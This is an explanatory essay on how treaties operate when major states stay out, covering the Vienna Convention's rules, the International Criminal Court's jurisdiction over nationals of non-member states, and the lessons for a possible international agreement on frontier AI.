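# Treaties without universal membership, from the International Criminal Court to a possible AI treaty

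## How treaties work when some states stay out

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. With narrow exceptions, it binds only the states that consent to it. This works well for an extradition treaty between two countries. Problems that cross many borders are harder, because the states whose conduct matters most are often the ones that refuse to join. The United States, China and Russia have stayed outside the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar crimes, and outside the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Both treaties operate without them. How much such treaties can achieve now matters for artificial intelligence too, because some proposals would start an international AI agreement without the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading systems.

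### From signature to withdrawal

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for making and leaving treaties. Negotiators first agree on a text, and states then sign it. For most large treaties, signing does not yet make a state a party. A signatory's one duty, under Article 18, is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. It gives full consent by ratifying the treaty, usually after a vote in its national parliament. A state that never signed can consent in one step, by accession. A state is a party only if it has consented and the treaty is in force for it, so a state that signed such a treaty but never ratified it is a non-party.

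A treaty enters into force, or becomes binding, on the terms set out in its text. If the text sets none, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the consent of every negotiating state, so any one of them could block the treaty. Large treaties therefore usually include a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty binds nobody until a stated number, share or list of states has ratified it. The Vienna Convention itself required 35 ratifications and had 118 parties in February 2026, according to its Wikipedia article. It opened for signature in May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. A low threshold lets willing states start early, while a high one protects them from taking on burdens that their competitors escape. If the clause lists particular states by name, each of them has a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

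A hesitant state may also join a treaty with reduced obligations by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies certain provisions for that state. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits this unless the treaty being joined forbids it or the reservation is incompatible with that treaty's object and purpose. Other members may object, but those that don't do so within twelve months are ordinarily treated as having accepted the reservation. The reservation reduces the other members' obligations towards the reserving state in the same way.

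A state's ability to leave a treaty depends mostly on the treaty's text. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement. The terms mainly cover withdrawal by a single state. Most withdrawal clauses set a notice period. In a set of 86 agreements that Finke cites, a four-month period falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten require longer notice. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it.

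Article 62 also lets a party leave a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, but only if those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke suggests that the emergence of a non-member with a realistic chance of overtaking the members in AI might meet that test.

### The consent rule and customary law

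Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party to it, unless that state consents. The legal commentary *Article 34* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states and treats it as the counterpart to the principle that parties must keep their treaties. It also notes that the rule is not absolute.

The next articles set out how outside states consent to obligations and rights. Under Article 35, a treaty creates an obligation for an outside state only if the parties intend it to and that state accepts the obligation expressly and in writing. Rights are easier to confer because Article 36 presumes the state's assent unless it indicates otherwise. A canal treaty could therefore open passage to all ships without every seafaring state having to sign. Article 37 limits the parties' power to revoke such rights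 and requires the outside state's agreement to change an obligation it has accepted.

Article 38 allows for a broader exception, in which a treaty rule can come to bind non-parties as customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and regard as law. For example, the United States signed the Vienna Convention itself in 1970 and has never ratified it, but the State Department regards many of its provisions as customary and applies them.

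Custom constrains a determined great power less than this example suggests. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a boundary rule from a 1958 convention bound West Germany, which had signed but not ratified it. The International Court of Justice disagreed, though it accepted that very wide participation in a treaty might make a rule custom, even quickly, if the participants included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. A limit on advanced AI that both the United States and China rejected would have trouble meeting that condition.

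A state can also avoid being bound by a customary rule if it opposes the rule openly and consistently while the rule is forming. Such a state is called a persistent objector. The classic authority is the Fisheries case of 1951, in which the International Court of Justice remarked that a ten-mile limit on closing lines across bays would in any event not apply to Norway, because Norway had always opposed it. Objecting does not exempt a state from the small class of peremptory norms, such as the prohibition of genocide. Lawyers disagree about how often the doctrine has exempted a state in practice, but a government with a good foreign ministry can at least preserve the argument.

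### Four routes to an outsider

A treaty cannot impose legal obligations on a state without that state's consent. Its members can still change what happens in their own courts, ports and markets, and those changes may affect states that stay out.

Territory is the most direct basis for applying a treaty to nationals of states that have not joined it. A state has authority over what people do on its soil, whatever their nationality. A French court can try a Canadian who robs a shop in Lyon without Canada's consent. The International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over nationals of non-members rests largely on the same principle.

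Members can also apply economic pressure. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes the long failure to stop oil tankers from discharging oil at sea. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited the discharges themselves, and ships exceeded the limits many times over. A new convention in 1978 instead required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost an operator some $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Parties must not treat ships from non-party states more favourably than each other's, so their ports can detain those ships too.

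A third influence is through norms, which can lead an outsider to change its conduct without a legal duty or a closed port. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, although the United States had never joined the 2008 treaty banning them. The company attributed the decision to a political environment that had made export approvals hard to obtain. It is difficult to say how much the treaty contributed to that environment, and the American government later sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine.

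Finally, members can build institutions whose work also covers states that have not joined. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty to take effect runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors. The network detected North Korea's nuclear tests, although North Korea has not signed the treaty.

### Demanding terms or wide membership

Softening a treaty's terms can persuade more states to join, but it also makes the treaty shallower. Downs and colleagues give the classic account of this tradeoff. They define a treaty's depth as how far its terms move states away from what they would have done without it. A treaty that ratifies existing plans has almost no depth, however many members it has and however well they comply. Their examples include the SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which cut the number of launchers but allowed total nuclear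 weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

Their model shows why deep treaties are hard to sustain. Suppose two states each charge 100 percent tariffs. Both gain from mutual cuts, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other keeps its word. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating. The only deterrent is retaliation, in which the injured state restores its own tariffs for some number of periods. In their example, a 5 percent cut needs a threat of two periods of retaliation, and even a threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 percent. The figures depend on the payoffs they assume, but the need for heavier punishment to sustain a deeper treaty does not.

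Governments that expect to break a treaty's rules now and then will keep its penalties low. Downs and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of leaving such states out, so that the rest can set and enforce a higher standard. That might explain why many demanding treaties have few members and many large ones demand little. Downs and colleagues write that they "do not know" whether states must choose between high standards and wide membership.

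Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined how the design of 211 global environmental treaties related to the number of ratifications they received up to 2006. Treaties with specific numerical targets had about 30 percent fewer ratifications, while monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Treaties that offered aid to all members had 79 percent more ratifications, and those that offered aid to developing countries had nearly 650 percent more.

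Bernauer and colleagues concede that if enforcement clauses don't seem to keep states out of environmental treaties, the reason may be that the clauses are too weak for governments to bother avoiding. Spilker and Koubi, who followed the ratification decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000, found that "hard" treaties deter ratification, as does a domestic requirement for a legislative supermajority. Precise obligations therefore seem to reduce participation, though money can offset some of this effect. It remains unclear whether strong enforcement also deters states, because environmental treaties contain so little of it.

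Treaties can sometimes avoid the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments. Bernauer and colleagues point to a formal model by Gilligan (2004) in which the trade-off appears only when all members must adopt the same level of policy. Membership can also grow over time. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* observes that many multilateral organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope for, and then expand. However, the economic model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* favours broad, shallow, short-lived agreements over narrow, deep, long-lived ones on welfare grounds, which counts against starting small and strict. The model concerns a public good like climate mitigation, where every contribution adds something, so its result should apply less to a danger that a single outsider could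 cause alone.

### Whether members would have behaved the same way anyway

Most states comply with most of their treaties, but this proves less than it seems to, because states choose which treaties to join. Downs and colleagues compare reading too much into compliance to the reasoning of a school-board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent, hears few wrong notes at the next concerts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestra has switched to easier pieces.

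The best-known test of whether treaties constrain the states that sign them concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, in which a state promises not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current transactions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) used yearly data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997 and, after a statistical correction for unobserved motives, concluded that the commitment itself had little constraining power. Signatories restricted payments in about 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in about 76 percent. But among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signature, and the IMF encouraged members to sign once they had removed their restrictions.

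Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. They argued that only governments that expect to comply will sign, and that once they have signed, they will try harder than others to comply when it becomes inconvenient. Simmons had earlier estimated the effect at up to 27 percentage points, against 13 in von Stein's version, and Simmons and Hopkins attributed much of the gap to modelling choices unrelated to selection. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to the original estimate. They also argued that good behaviour before signature may itself be an effect of the treaty, if a government reforms in order to join. That is plausible, but the government might have reformed without a treaty, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which happened.

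Differences between the states that join a treaty and those that stay out can also make the treaty look worse than it is. The Washington Monthly reported a puzzling finding in political science that states which join human rights treaties are more likely to commit abuses. *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (Lupu 2013) argues that researchers can't infer a treaty's effect from such comparisons unless they first correct for which states join.

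It is especially hard to tell whether a treaty changes what states do when the great powers stay out, because the states with the most to give up are often the ones missing. A member giving up something it wanted to keep, or an outsider changing course after the treaty appears, is better evidence of a treaty's effect than a high compliance rate.

### Where frontier AI and its chips come from

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is concentrated in the United States and China. The two countries host around 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, an early 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations. In 2024 they together released 73 cutting-edge models, while the rest of the world released 13. Finke cites a 2026 estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

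The hardware comes from more countries. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC relies on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only firm that sells the kind needed for the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory, and Japanese companies supply essential materials and equipment. A coalition without the United States and China would therefore include few of the leading developers but could include several of the suppliers they depend on.

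## How the International Criminal Court reaches people from non-member states

The International Criminal Court (ICC) sits in The Hague and can try individuals, but not states, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and, within narrow limits, aggression. Its reach extends to citizens of states that never joined it, and it has issued arrest warrants for the sitting leaders of two of them, Russia and Israel. Both governments say it has no such authority.

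### The Rome Statute and its members

A conference in Rome adopted the court's founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, on 17 July 1998 by a vote of 120 to 7, with 21 abstentions. The conference kept no record of individual votes, but the United States, China and Israel acknowledged voting against it.

Article 126 of the treaty required 60 ratifications but did not specify which states they had to come from, so no single government could delay the court's creation. Ten states ratified together on 11 April 2002, bringing the total above 60, and the treaty entered into force on 1 July. The court has no power over crimes committed before that date. For a state that joins later, its jurisdiction normally starts when the treaty takes effect for that state.

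Article 120 forbids reservations, but Article 124 lets new members refuse, for their first seven years, the court's jurisdiction over war crimes committed by their nationals or on their territory. Non-members have no equivalent option, and American negotiators complained that the treaty exposed non-members in ways that it did not expose members.

The court had 125 member states in late November 2026, but seven had given notice that they would leave, which takes a year. Almost all of Europe and Latin America belongs, as do Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. China, India, Russia and the United States, which have the largest standing armed forces according to an article in Justice, do not. Britain and France are the only members among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The United States signed in 2000, but in May 2002 the Bush administration told the United Nations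 that it would not ratify, which an archived White House fact sheet calls "unsigning". Russia also signed in 2000 and withdrew its signature in 2016.

### Whose consent the court needs

The negotiators in Rome fought hardest over which states would have to consent before the court could act. Kaul, who negotiated for Germany and later became a judge of the court, describes the rival drafts in *Preconditions to the Exercise of Jurisdiction*. Germany wanted the court to have jurisdiction everywhere, arguing that any state may already try these crimes. South Korea proposed that the court could act if any one of four states was a member: the state where the crime took place, the accused's state of nationality, the victim's state of nationality, or the state holding the accused. The United States wanted to require the consent of the accused's own state. The final text kept the first two of South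 Korea's options. On the last day the United States proposed an amendment to reopen the point, but delegates voted 113 to 17, with 25 abstentions, not to consider it.

Under Article 12(2), the court may act if either the state where the crime took place or the state of the accused person's nationality is a member. A ship or aircraft counts as the territory of the state that registered it. The court therefore has jurisdiction over a soldier from a non-member state who commits a war crime in a member state, but Article 12(2) does not give it jurisdiction if the soldier commits the same crime at home. *High Crimes and Misconceptions* (Morris, 2001) illustrates how large this gap is with the example of Pol Pot. If the court had existed in the 1970s and Cambodia had not joined, Article 12(2) would not have allowed the court to try him for killing Cambodians in Cambodia.

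Even when the court has jurisdiction, a member state must still refer the situation to the prosecutor, or the prosecutor must get permission from a panel of judges, called a pre-trial chamber, to open an investigation on his or her own initiative.

A non-member can also consent without joining. Article 12(3) lets it lodge a declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, and it then has the same duty to cooperate as a member. Ukraine did this twice, in 2014 and 2015, long before it ratified the treaty. Its second declaration covered crimes on its territory from 20 February 2014, with no end date. This satisfies the consent rule for Ukraine, but the declaration also exposes Russians to the court's jurisdiction, and Russia has not consented.

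The last route needs no consent from either state. Under Article 13(b), the Security Council can refer a situation anywhere in the world to the court, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It did so for Darfur in Sudan in 2005 and for Libya in 2011, though neither country was a member of the court. Morris suggests that even this arguably rests on consent, because a state that joins the United Nations agrees to cooperate with such decisions.

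Three permanent members of the Council are outside the court, and each can veto a referral. Russia and China vetoed one for Syria in 2014. The two referrals that passed each gave other non-member states exclusive jurisdiction over their own personnel, so the court could prosecute a Libyan officer but not an American pilot over Libya. The Council can also halt a case for twelve months at a time under Article 16. When a case depends on the Council, great powers outside the treaty can therefore direct the court at others and shield their own people. They have no such control over the territorial route, because they would need a Council resolution to block a case, and France or Britain could veto it.

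### National courts first, and no police

Under the principle of complementarity in Article 17, the court must turn down a case that a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. A state is unwilling if, for example, it holds sham proceedings to shield the accused or allows delays that are inconsistent with an intent to bring them to trial. It is unable if its justice system has collapsed or is unavailable.

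Non-members benefit from this rule too. When the prosecutor opens an investigation without a Council referral, Article 18 requires the prosecutor to notify every state that would normally have jurisdiction, and each has a month to reply that it is already investigating. If a state asks, the prosecutor must then defer to it unless the judges decide otherwise. A government that objects to foreign judges can investigate its own soldiers, but the court decides whether the investigation is genuine, which many governments dislike.

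Article 86 obliges member states to "cooperate fully" with the court, and Article 89 obliges them to arrest and surrender the people it seeks. The court can only invite non-members to help. As Libnanews' *CPI* (2026) explains, the court has no police force, and Article 63 requires the accused to be present at trial. A warrant therefore leads to no trial if the person stays at home in a state unwilling to surrender them, though it limits where they can safely travel.

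### Ukraine, Gaza and Myanmar

The case against the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, uses the territorial route. The prosecutors allege that he is responsible for the war crime of unlawfully deporting and transferring children from occupied parts of Ukraine to Russia. Russia's refusal to join the court does not block the case, because the children were in Ukraine when the alleged crime began. Ukraine was not yet a member when the court issued the arrest warrant on 17 March 2023, but its second declaration covered the period of the alleged crime. Some forty member states had referred the situation in 2022, so the prosecutor did not need the judges' permission to investigate.

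Gaza is a harder case because the court first had to decide whether Palestine could count as the territorial state. Palestine acceded to the Rome Statute in January 2015. In February 2021 a pre-trial chamber ruled two to one that Palestine was a state for the purposes of Article 12 and that the court's territorial jurisdiction covered Gaza, the West Bank and East Jerusalem. The majority said it was not deciding whether Palestine was a state under general international law. This narrow reasoning let the case proceed, but a government that does not recognise Palestine has little reason to find it persuasive.

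In November 2024 the court issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity in Gaza. According to Amnesty International's *Global* (2025), it issued one at the same time for the Hamas commander Mohammed Deif, whom Israel had reported killed. The 7 October 2023 attack took place in Israel, which is not a member, so for crimes committed there the court relied on the attackers' nationality, the other ground for jurisdiction in Article 12(2). Israel has challenged the court's jurisdiction. The pre-trial chamber dismissed the challenge as premature, but in April 2025 the appeals judges told it to consider the substance. The warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant were still outstanding in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of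 justice'*.

The alleged conduct in these two cases happened mainly inside Ukraine and Gaza, but the Myanmar case required a broader interpretation of territory. From August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 members of the Rohingya minority across the border into Bangladesh. Myanmar has never joined the court, but Bangladesh has been a member since 2010. The killings, rapes and burnings took place in Myanmar, which seemed to put them outside the court's jurisdiction.

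The prosecutor asked the judges about one crime, deportation. Driving people from their homes to elsewhere in the same country is forcible transfer, but deportation requires that they cross an international border. The crossing is part of the crime, and it ended in Bangladesh. On 6 September 2018 a pre-trial chamber agreed that the court has jurisdiction if at least one element of a crime, or part of one, takes place on a member's territory. The chamber compared this with national criminal laws, many of which apply when only part of an offence happens inside the country. For example, if someone in one country shoots and kills a person in another, both countries can usually prosecute.

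Another chamber authorised a full investigation in November 2019, and in November 2024 the prosecutor requested a warrant for Min Aung Hlaing, the head of Myanmar's military. The court cannot prosecute killings that took place entirely inside Myanmar as separate crimes, but it may consider them as evidence of how the army forced people to flee.

It is not clear how small a part of a crime can take place in a member state and still give the court jurisdiction. In 2019 lawyers for Syrian refugees asked the prosecutor to apply the same reasoning to people whom the Syrian government had driven into Jordan, a member state. That is an easy extension, since the legal elements are the same. Covering a crime linked to a member state only by, for example, a payment through one of its banks or the suffering of victims' relatives there would be a bigger step. The judges required an element or part of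 the crime to occur in a member state, so a later effect there should not be enough. Sadat (2024) treats the ruling as a "geographic extension" of the court's jurisdiction and lists it among the practical challenges to that jurisdiction.

### The exception for aggression

Members chose a different rule for the crime of aggression, roughly the planning or waging of an illegal war by someone who controls a state's political or military action. They agreed on a definition at a conference in Kampala in 2010, and the court's jurisdiction over the crime began in July 2018. Under Article 15 bis(5), the court may not act on aggression committed by a non-member's nationals or on its territory. Members can also opt out by declaration.

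The court can therefore charge Putin with deporting Ukrainian children but not with invading Ukraine. Ukraine's accession did not change this, because Russia is still not a member. Only a Security Council referral would lift the exclusion, and Russia would veto one. An article in Mondial (2023) calls the wording "surreal" and notes that the United States strongly supported it in Kampala. Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, have since agreed to set up a separate tribunal for the crime of aggression.

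At a special session in July 2025, some members tried to give the court the same jurisdiction over aggression as it has over the other crimes. *United States Statement* (Rubinstein, 2025), the State Department legal adviser's address to the session, began with the president's order imposing sanctions on the court. Members postponed the question until 2029.

The exclusion shows that a court can work with a full consent requirement for outsiders. But it also exempts most of the leaders who are most likely to start a large war, because their states have not joined.

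### Can members pass on a power over other states' citizens?

The United States objects, based on the consent rule, that the Rome Statute binds states that never agreed to it because it lets a court try their citizens. Verfassungsblog (2024) calls this the "treaty-based objection" and discusses it in connection with the Russian and Israeli cases.

The objection that the Rome Statute binds states that never joined it is weak in its simple form. The statute places no obligations on Russia, which need not arrest Putin, help fund the court or respond to its requests. The court can try Russians, but Russians abroad are already subject to the courts of other countries. In May 2022 a Kyiv court convicted a Russian soldier, Vadim Shishimarin, of killing a civilian, and it did not need Moscow's permission.

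Dapo Akande, an international lawyer at Oxford, gave the best-known defence of the court's jurisdiction over nationals of non-member states in 2003. A state may use its territorial authority over foreigners itself or hand a suspect to another state for trial. Akande argues that it may equally delegate this authority to an international court, and that ICC members have done so. They pass on a power they already hold, and the accused person's state loses nothing it was entitled to. A student law journal's *The Delegation Theory and the International Criminal Court's Jurisdiction* describes this as the mainstream view. Cormier (2020), in *The Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court over Nationals of Non-States Parties*, reaches a similar result at book length, arguing that delegated territorial power, together with the consent to Security Council referrals implied by UN membership,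 covers nearly every situation the Rome Statute envisages.

Critics reply that a state's power to try foreigners in its own courts does not include a power to give that job to an international body. Casey and Rivkin (2018) examine universal and territorial jurisdiction and conclude that neither supports the court's claims unless every affected state consents. Sekulow and Ash (2020) wrote *The Issue of ICC Jurisdiction over Nationals of Non-Consenting, Non-Party States* specifically to refute Akande.

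Both sides argue from precedent, but the precedents don't quite fit the ICC. The Allies tried German leaders at Nuremberg without asking a German government, but they were governing Germany at the time. Treaties against hijacking and hostage-taking allow members to prosecute nationals of non-members, and the United States relied on one to convict Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese citizen, of taking hostages on a Jordanian airliner, although Lebanon had not joined the hostage convention. Scharf (2001), in *The ICC's Jurisdiction over the Nationals of Non-party States*, says that the American legal argument "rests on shaky foundations" and warns of its unintended repercussions. Yunis was tried in an ordinary American court, however, so his case counters the claim that treaties can never expose non-members' nationals to prosecution but leaves open whether states can delegate that power to an international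 court.

Morris has a more interesting objection. She accepts that some ICC cases are only about an individual's guilt, but argues that when the accused carried out official policy, the real question is whether the state acted lawfully. Scharf opens with an example of such a policy, the American missile strike of August 1998 on a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that officials in Washington said was making chemical weapons. A trial over such a strike would have one defendant, but it would settle a dispute between the United States and Sudan. States normally choose whether to let judges settle their disputes, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears cases between states, can do so only with their consent.

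Morris thinks states have good reasons for keeping that choice. Diplomats can leave a quarrel unresolved, find a compromise or let the loser save face, while a court names a wrongdoer and sets a precedent. Stronger states also lose their bargaining advantage in court, though not everyone will see that as a drawback. She concludes that the court's jurisdiction over non-members' nationals "cannot be satisfactorily justified".

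Her description of these trials seems right, but it doesn't fully support her conclusion. A national court that tries a foreign soldier for following an unlawful order also judges the policy behind the order, and international law allows this within limits. Her objection must therefore be that an international judgment carries so much more weight than a national one that it needs separate consent. That is a reasonable view of how the court should have been designed, but it is harder to find a rule of law that required such consent.

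Even if states can generally delegate jurisdiction to the court, a member can delegate only the jurisdiction it has. The Oslo Accords of the 1990s left criminal jurisdiction over Israelis in the Palestinian territories to Israel, and Afghanistan agreed that the United States would have jurisdiction over American troops. Israel argues that Palestine therefore had no jurisdiction over Israelis to delegate. The court's defenders answer that such agreements limit how a state uses its authority but do not remove it. The chamber that ruled on Palestine in 2021 left the Oslo question for later.

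Some lawyers avoid the problem by rejecting delegation. 9BR Chambers (2019), a group of barristers who made a submission on the Palestinian situation, contrast the prosecutor's delegation theory with one in which the court exercises the international community's right to punish. Sadat defends a version that she calls conferral. On that view, side agreements between two states cannot limit the court, but the offence must be a crime under general international law, not merely one that the members wrote into their treaty.

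The court treats its jurisdiction over nationals of non-member states as settled. Article 119 provides that the court decides disputes about its own judicial functions, and its judges have repeatedly accepted this jurisdiction. In the Myanmar ruling, they added that more than 120 states could create a court whose legal existence even non-members must recognise, but that this did not give it automatic jurisdiction over everyone. Governments that never accepted Article 119 still consider the question open.

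### Presidents and prime ministers

Delegation is hardest to justify when the accused leads a country. International law gives a sitting head of state immunity from the criminal courts of other states. In the *Arrest Warrant* case of 2002, the ICJ held that a serving foreign minister also has this immunity, even when accused of war crimes. So Ukraine's courts can try a Russian soldier, but not Putin while he is president. If Ukraine lacks the power to try him, it is hard to see how it could delegate that power.

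Two articles of the Rome Statute treat immunity differently. Article 27 removes any immunity before the court, whether the accused is a head of state or a junior official. Article 98(1) forbids the court to request a surrender that would make a state violate its obligations on the immunity of another state's officials. Among members, the two articles don't conflict because each state gave up its own leaders' immunity by joining, but non-members have not given up theirs.

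The court sought Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, over atrocities in Darfur, but for a decade he went on visiting member states that declined to arrest him. The judges ruled against several of those states, but their reasons kept changing. In 2011 they held that customary law recognised no immunity before international courts. In 2014 they held instead that the Security Council had implicitly waived al-Bashir's immunity when it ordered Sudan to cooperate. By 2017 they held that the Council's referral had put Sudan in the position of a member, so Article 27 applied to it.

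The Appeals Chamber tried to settle the matter on 6 May 2019, in a case about al-Bashir's visit to Jordan two years earlier. It held that heads of state have never had immunity from international courts under customary law. They have immunity from other states' courts because states are equals and should not judge each other, but the judges reasoned that an international court acts for the community of states. When Jordan's police make an arrest at the court's request, they are helping the court rather than exercising Jordan's own power over a foreign president. The Chamber also endorsed the argument from the Council's referral, so it could have ruled against Jordan without the broader claim about custom.

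The court could not rely on a Security Council referral when Mongolia, a member, received Putin on an official visit in September 2024, because the Council has never referred Ukraine to the court. Mongolia said that Putin's immunity prevented it from arresting him. On 24 October 2024, a pre-trial chamber disagreed, holding that members must arrest anyone the court seeks, whatever the person's office or nationality, and that Russia did not have to waive Putin's immunity first. It reported Mongolia to the court's governing Assembly. This is the furthest the court has taken its authority over outsiders, because it applied Article 27 to the leader of a state that had neither joined nor come under a Council referral.

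I would not call this point settled, even among people who accept the delegation argument. — 

France, a founding member, said in November 2024 that Netanyahu had immunity because Israel was outside the court, and that France would have to take this into account if the court asked for his arrest. Critics of the 2019 judgment add that it leaves Article 98(1) with very little effect. They also ask what makes a court international enough to override immunity, since it would be odd if two states that cannot try a foreign president separately could do so by signing a treaty with each other. A court with 125 members has a better claim to represent the community of states, but nobody has established the threshold. Sadat accepts that the court must be international. In her account, heads of state lose their immunity only before "international courts".

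Non-member states have begun to respond jointly. After a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders declared that state consent and the immunities of state officials were "of paramount importance". IBTimes UK's *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit With Vladimir Putin* points out that the declaration did not amend the Rome Statute or cancel Putin's warrant. The declaration could still matter, because the court's position on immunity depends on customary law, and states' statements about what they regard as law are part of the evidence for custom.

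Members are under pressure to limit the court's reach. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) cites media reports that some members have proposed exempting heads of state, or curbing jurisdiction over non-members' nationals, in response to American sanctions. Formal change would be difficult, because an amendment to Article 12 or Article 27 takes effect only after seven-eighths of the members, currently 110 states, ratify it.

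## What the International Criminal Court has changed

By the end of 2025 the court's prosecutors had opened investigations into 17 situations, the court's word for a conflict or wave of violence in a particular place. Until 2016 all of them were in Africa. Judges had issued about 60 arrest warrants, and about 30 suspects were still at large. One of them, the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony, has evaded arrest since 2005.

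The court had convicted nine people of war crimes or crimes against humanity, and a few more of interfering with witnesses. It had acquitted four, including Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of the Democratic Republic of Congo, who won his appeal in 2018. Its cases against Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, and his deputy, William Ruto, collapsed before a verdict when witnesses withdrew or changed their accounts.

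All nine convicts belonged to rebel groups or militias. Only one, Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, came from a country that had never joined the court. He led a militia that fought for Sudan's government in Darfur. He surrendered in the Central African Republic in 2020, the year after Omar al-Bashir lost power.

The court's nine convictions in 23 years are too few to frighten many commanders. If the court has changed much, it has done so mainly by influencing people it never tried, which is harder to measure. Dancy (2024) describes scholars as still divided over whether international prosecutions deter some atrocities, deter none, or make violence worse.

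### Who joins, and why it matters for the statistics

Any comparison of members with outsiders depends on which states choose to join. Simmons and Danner (2010) studied that choice in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*. They tracked up to 189 countries each quarter from 1998 to 2007 and estimated how quickly different kinds of state ratified the Rome Statute. They compared the other kinds with a baseline of non-democracies that had no civil war between 1990 and 1997.

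Democracies without a recent civil war ratified at more than twelve times the baseline rate, which is unsurprising, since they had little reason to expect prosecutions. But non-democracies with a recent civil war also joined quickly, at nearly three times the baseline rate, while democracies with a recent civil war joined at just over a third of the baseline rate.

Simmons and Danner argue that some governments join the court to restrict their own future conduct. A government that has fought a brutal war cannot easily persuade its opponents that it will behave better next time, especially if its own courts are weak. Joining makes the promise more believable because it exposes the government's officials to prosecution. A democracy with working courts can make the same promise without giving up any control.

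A more cynical explanation is that these governments wanted help against rebels. The Rome Statute makes that risky, because a government has to refer a whole situation and cannot limit the referral to its enemies. Simmons and Danner also found that states with ongoing civil wars were not especially quick to join, which counts against the cynical explanation but doesn't rule it out. Uganda referred its war with Kony's Lord's Resistance Army to the court, and although the prosecutor promised to look at crimes by all sides, the court has charged only members of the rebel group. Simmons and Danner infer governments' motives from the pattern of ratifications, because public statements reveal very little.

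The same study found that countries with larger armed forces were slower to join. Many of the states most capable of fighting large wars are therefore not members. Many of the states that did join had just been through a war, and killings there might have fallen even if they had not joined.

### Killings of civilians

Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, tried to find out whether the court reduces killings after accounting for these differences. Their sample ran from 1989 to 2011 and included 264 rebel groups and 101 countries that had experienced a civil war since 1945. By 2011, 52 of the countries had ratified the Rome Statute. They used a dataset built from media reports to count the civilians each government and rebel group deliberately killed each year.

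Ratification was associated with a large fall in killings of civilians by governments. For every 100 civilians killed by a government outside the court, the model predicts about 53 killed by an otherwise similar government inside it. Killings also fell as the prosecutor became more active worldwide and as countries wrote international crimes into their own law. A one-step increase on a four-point scale of domestic legal reform was associated with about 39 percent fewer killings.

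Jo and Simmons attribute this partly to prosecutorial deterrence, the fear of trial and punishment, and partly to social deterrence, the fear of losing aid, allies or support at home. In countries that had ratified the Rome Statute, each additional human rights organisation was associated with three to six fewer killings, while in other countries there was almost no association. The association with foreign aid followed a similar pattern. The court may matter partly because it gives campaigners and donors a standard that the government has publicly accepted.

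The weak point is again selection, since a new government might join the court and restrain its army for the same reason. Jo and Simmons controlled for regime type, continuing civil war, killings by rebels, and earlier trials and amnesties. They also matched ratifying countries with similar ones that had not ratified, and the result held. They accept that matching cannot correct for differences they could not observe, such as a president's private intentions.

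The measure of the prosecutor's activity counts the court's work around the world, so the effect of that work is hard to separate from the effects of anything else that changed globally during the 2000s. The data also end before the court's first conviction. The Philippines joined in late 2011, and a few years later its police killed thousands of people in a campaign against drugs, so membership does not restrain every government, whatever it does on average.

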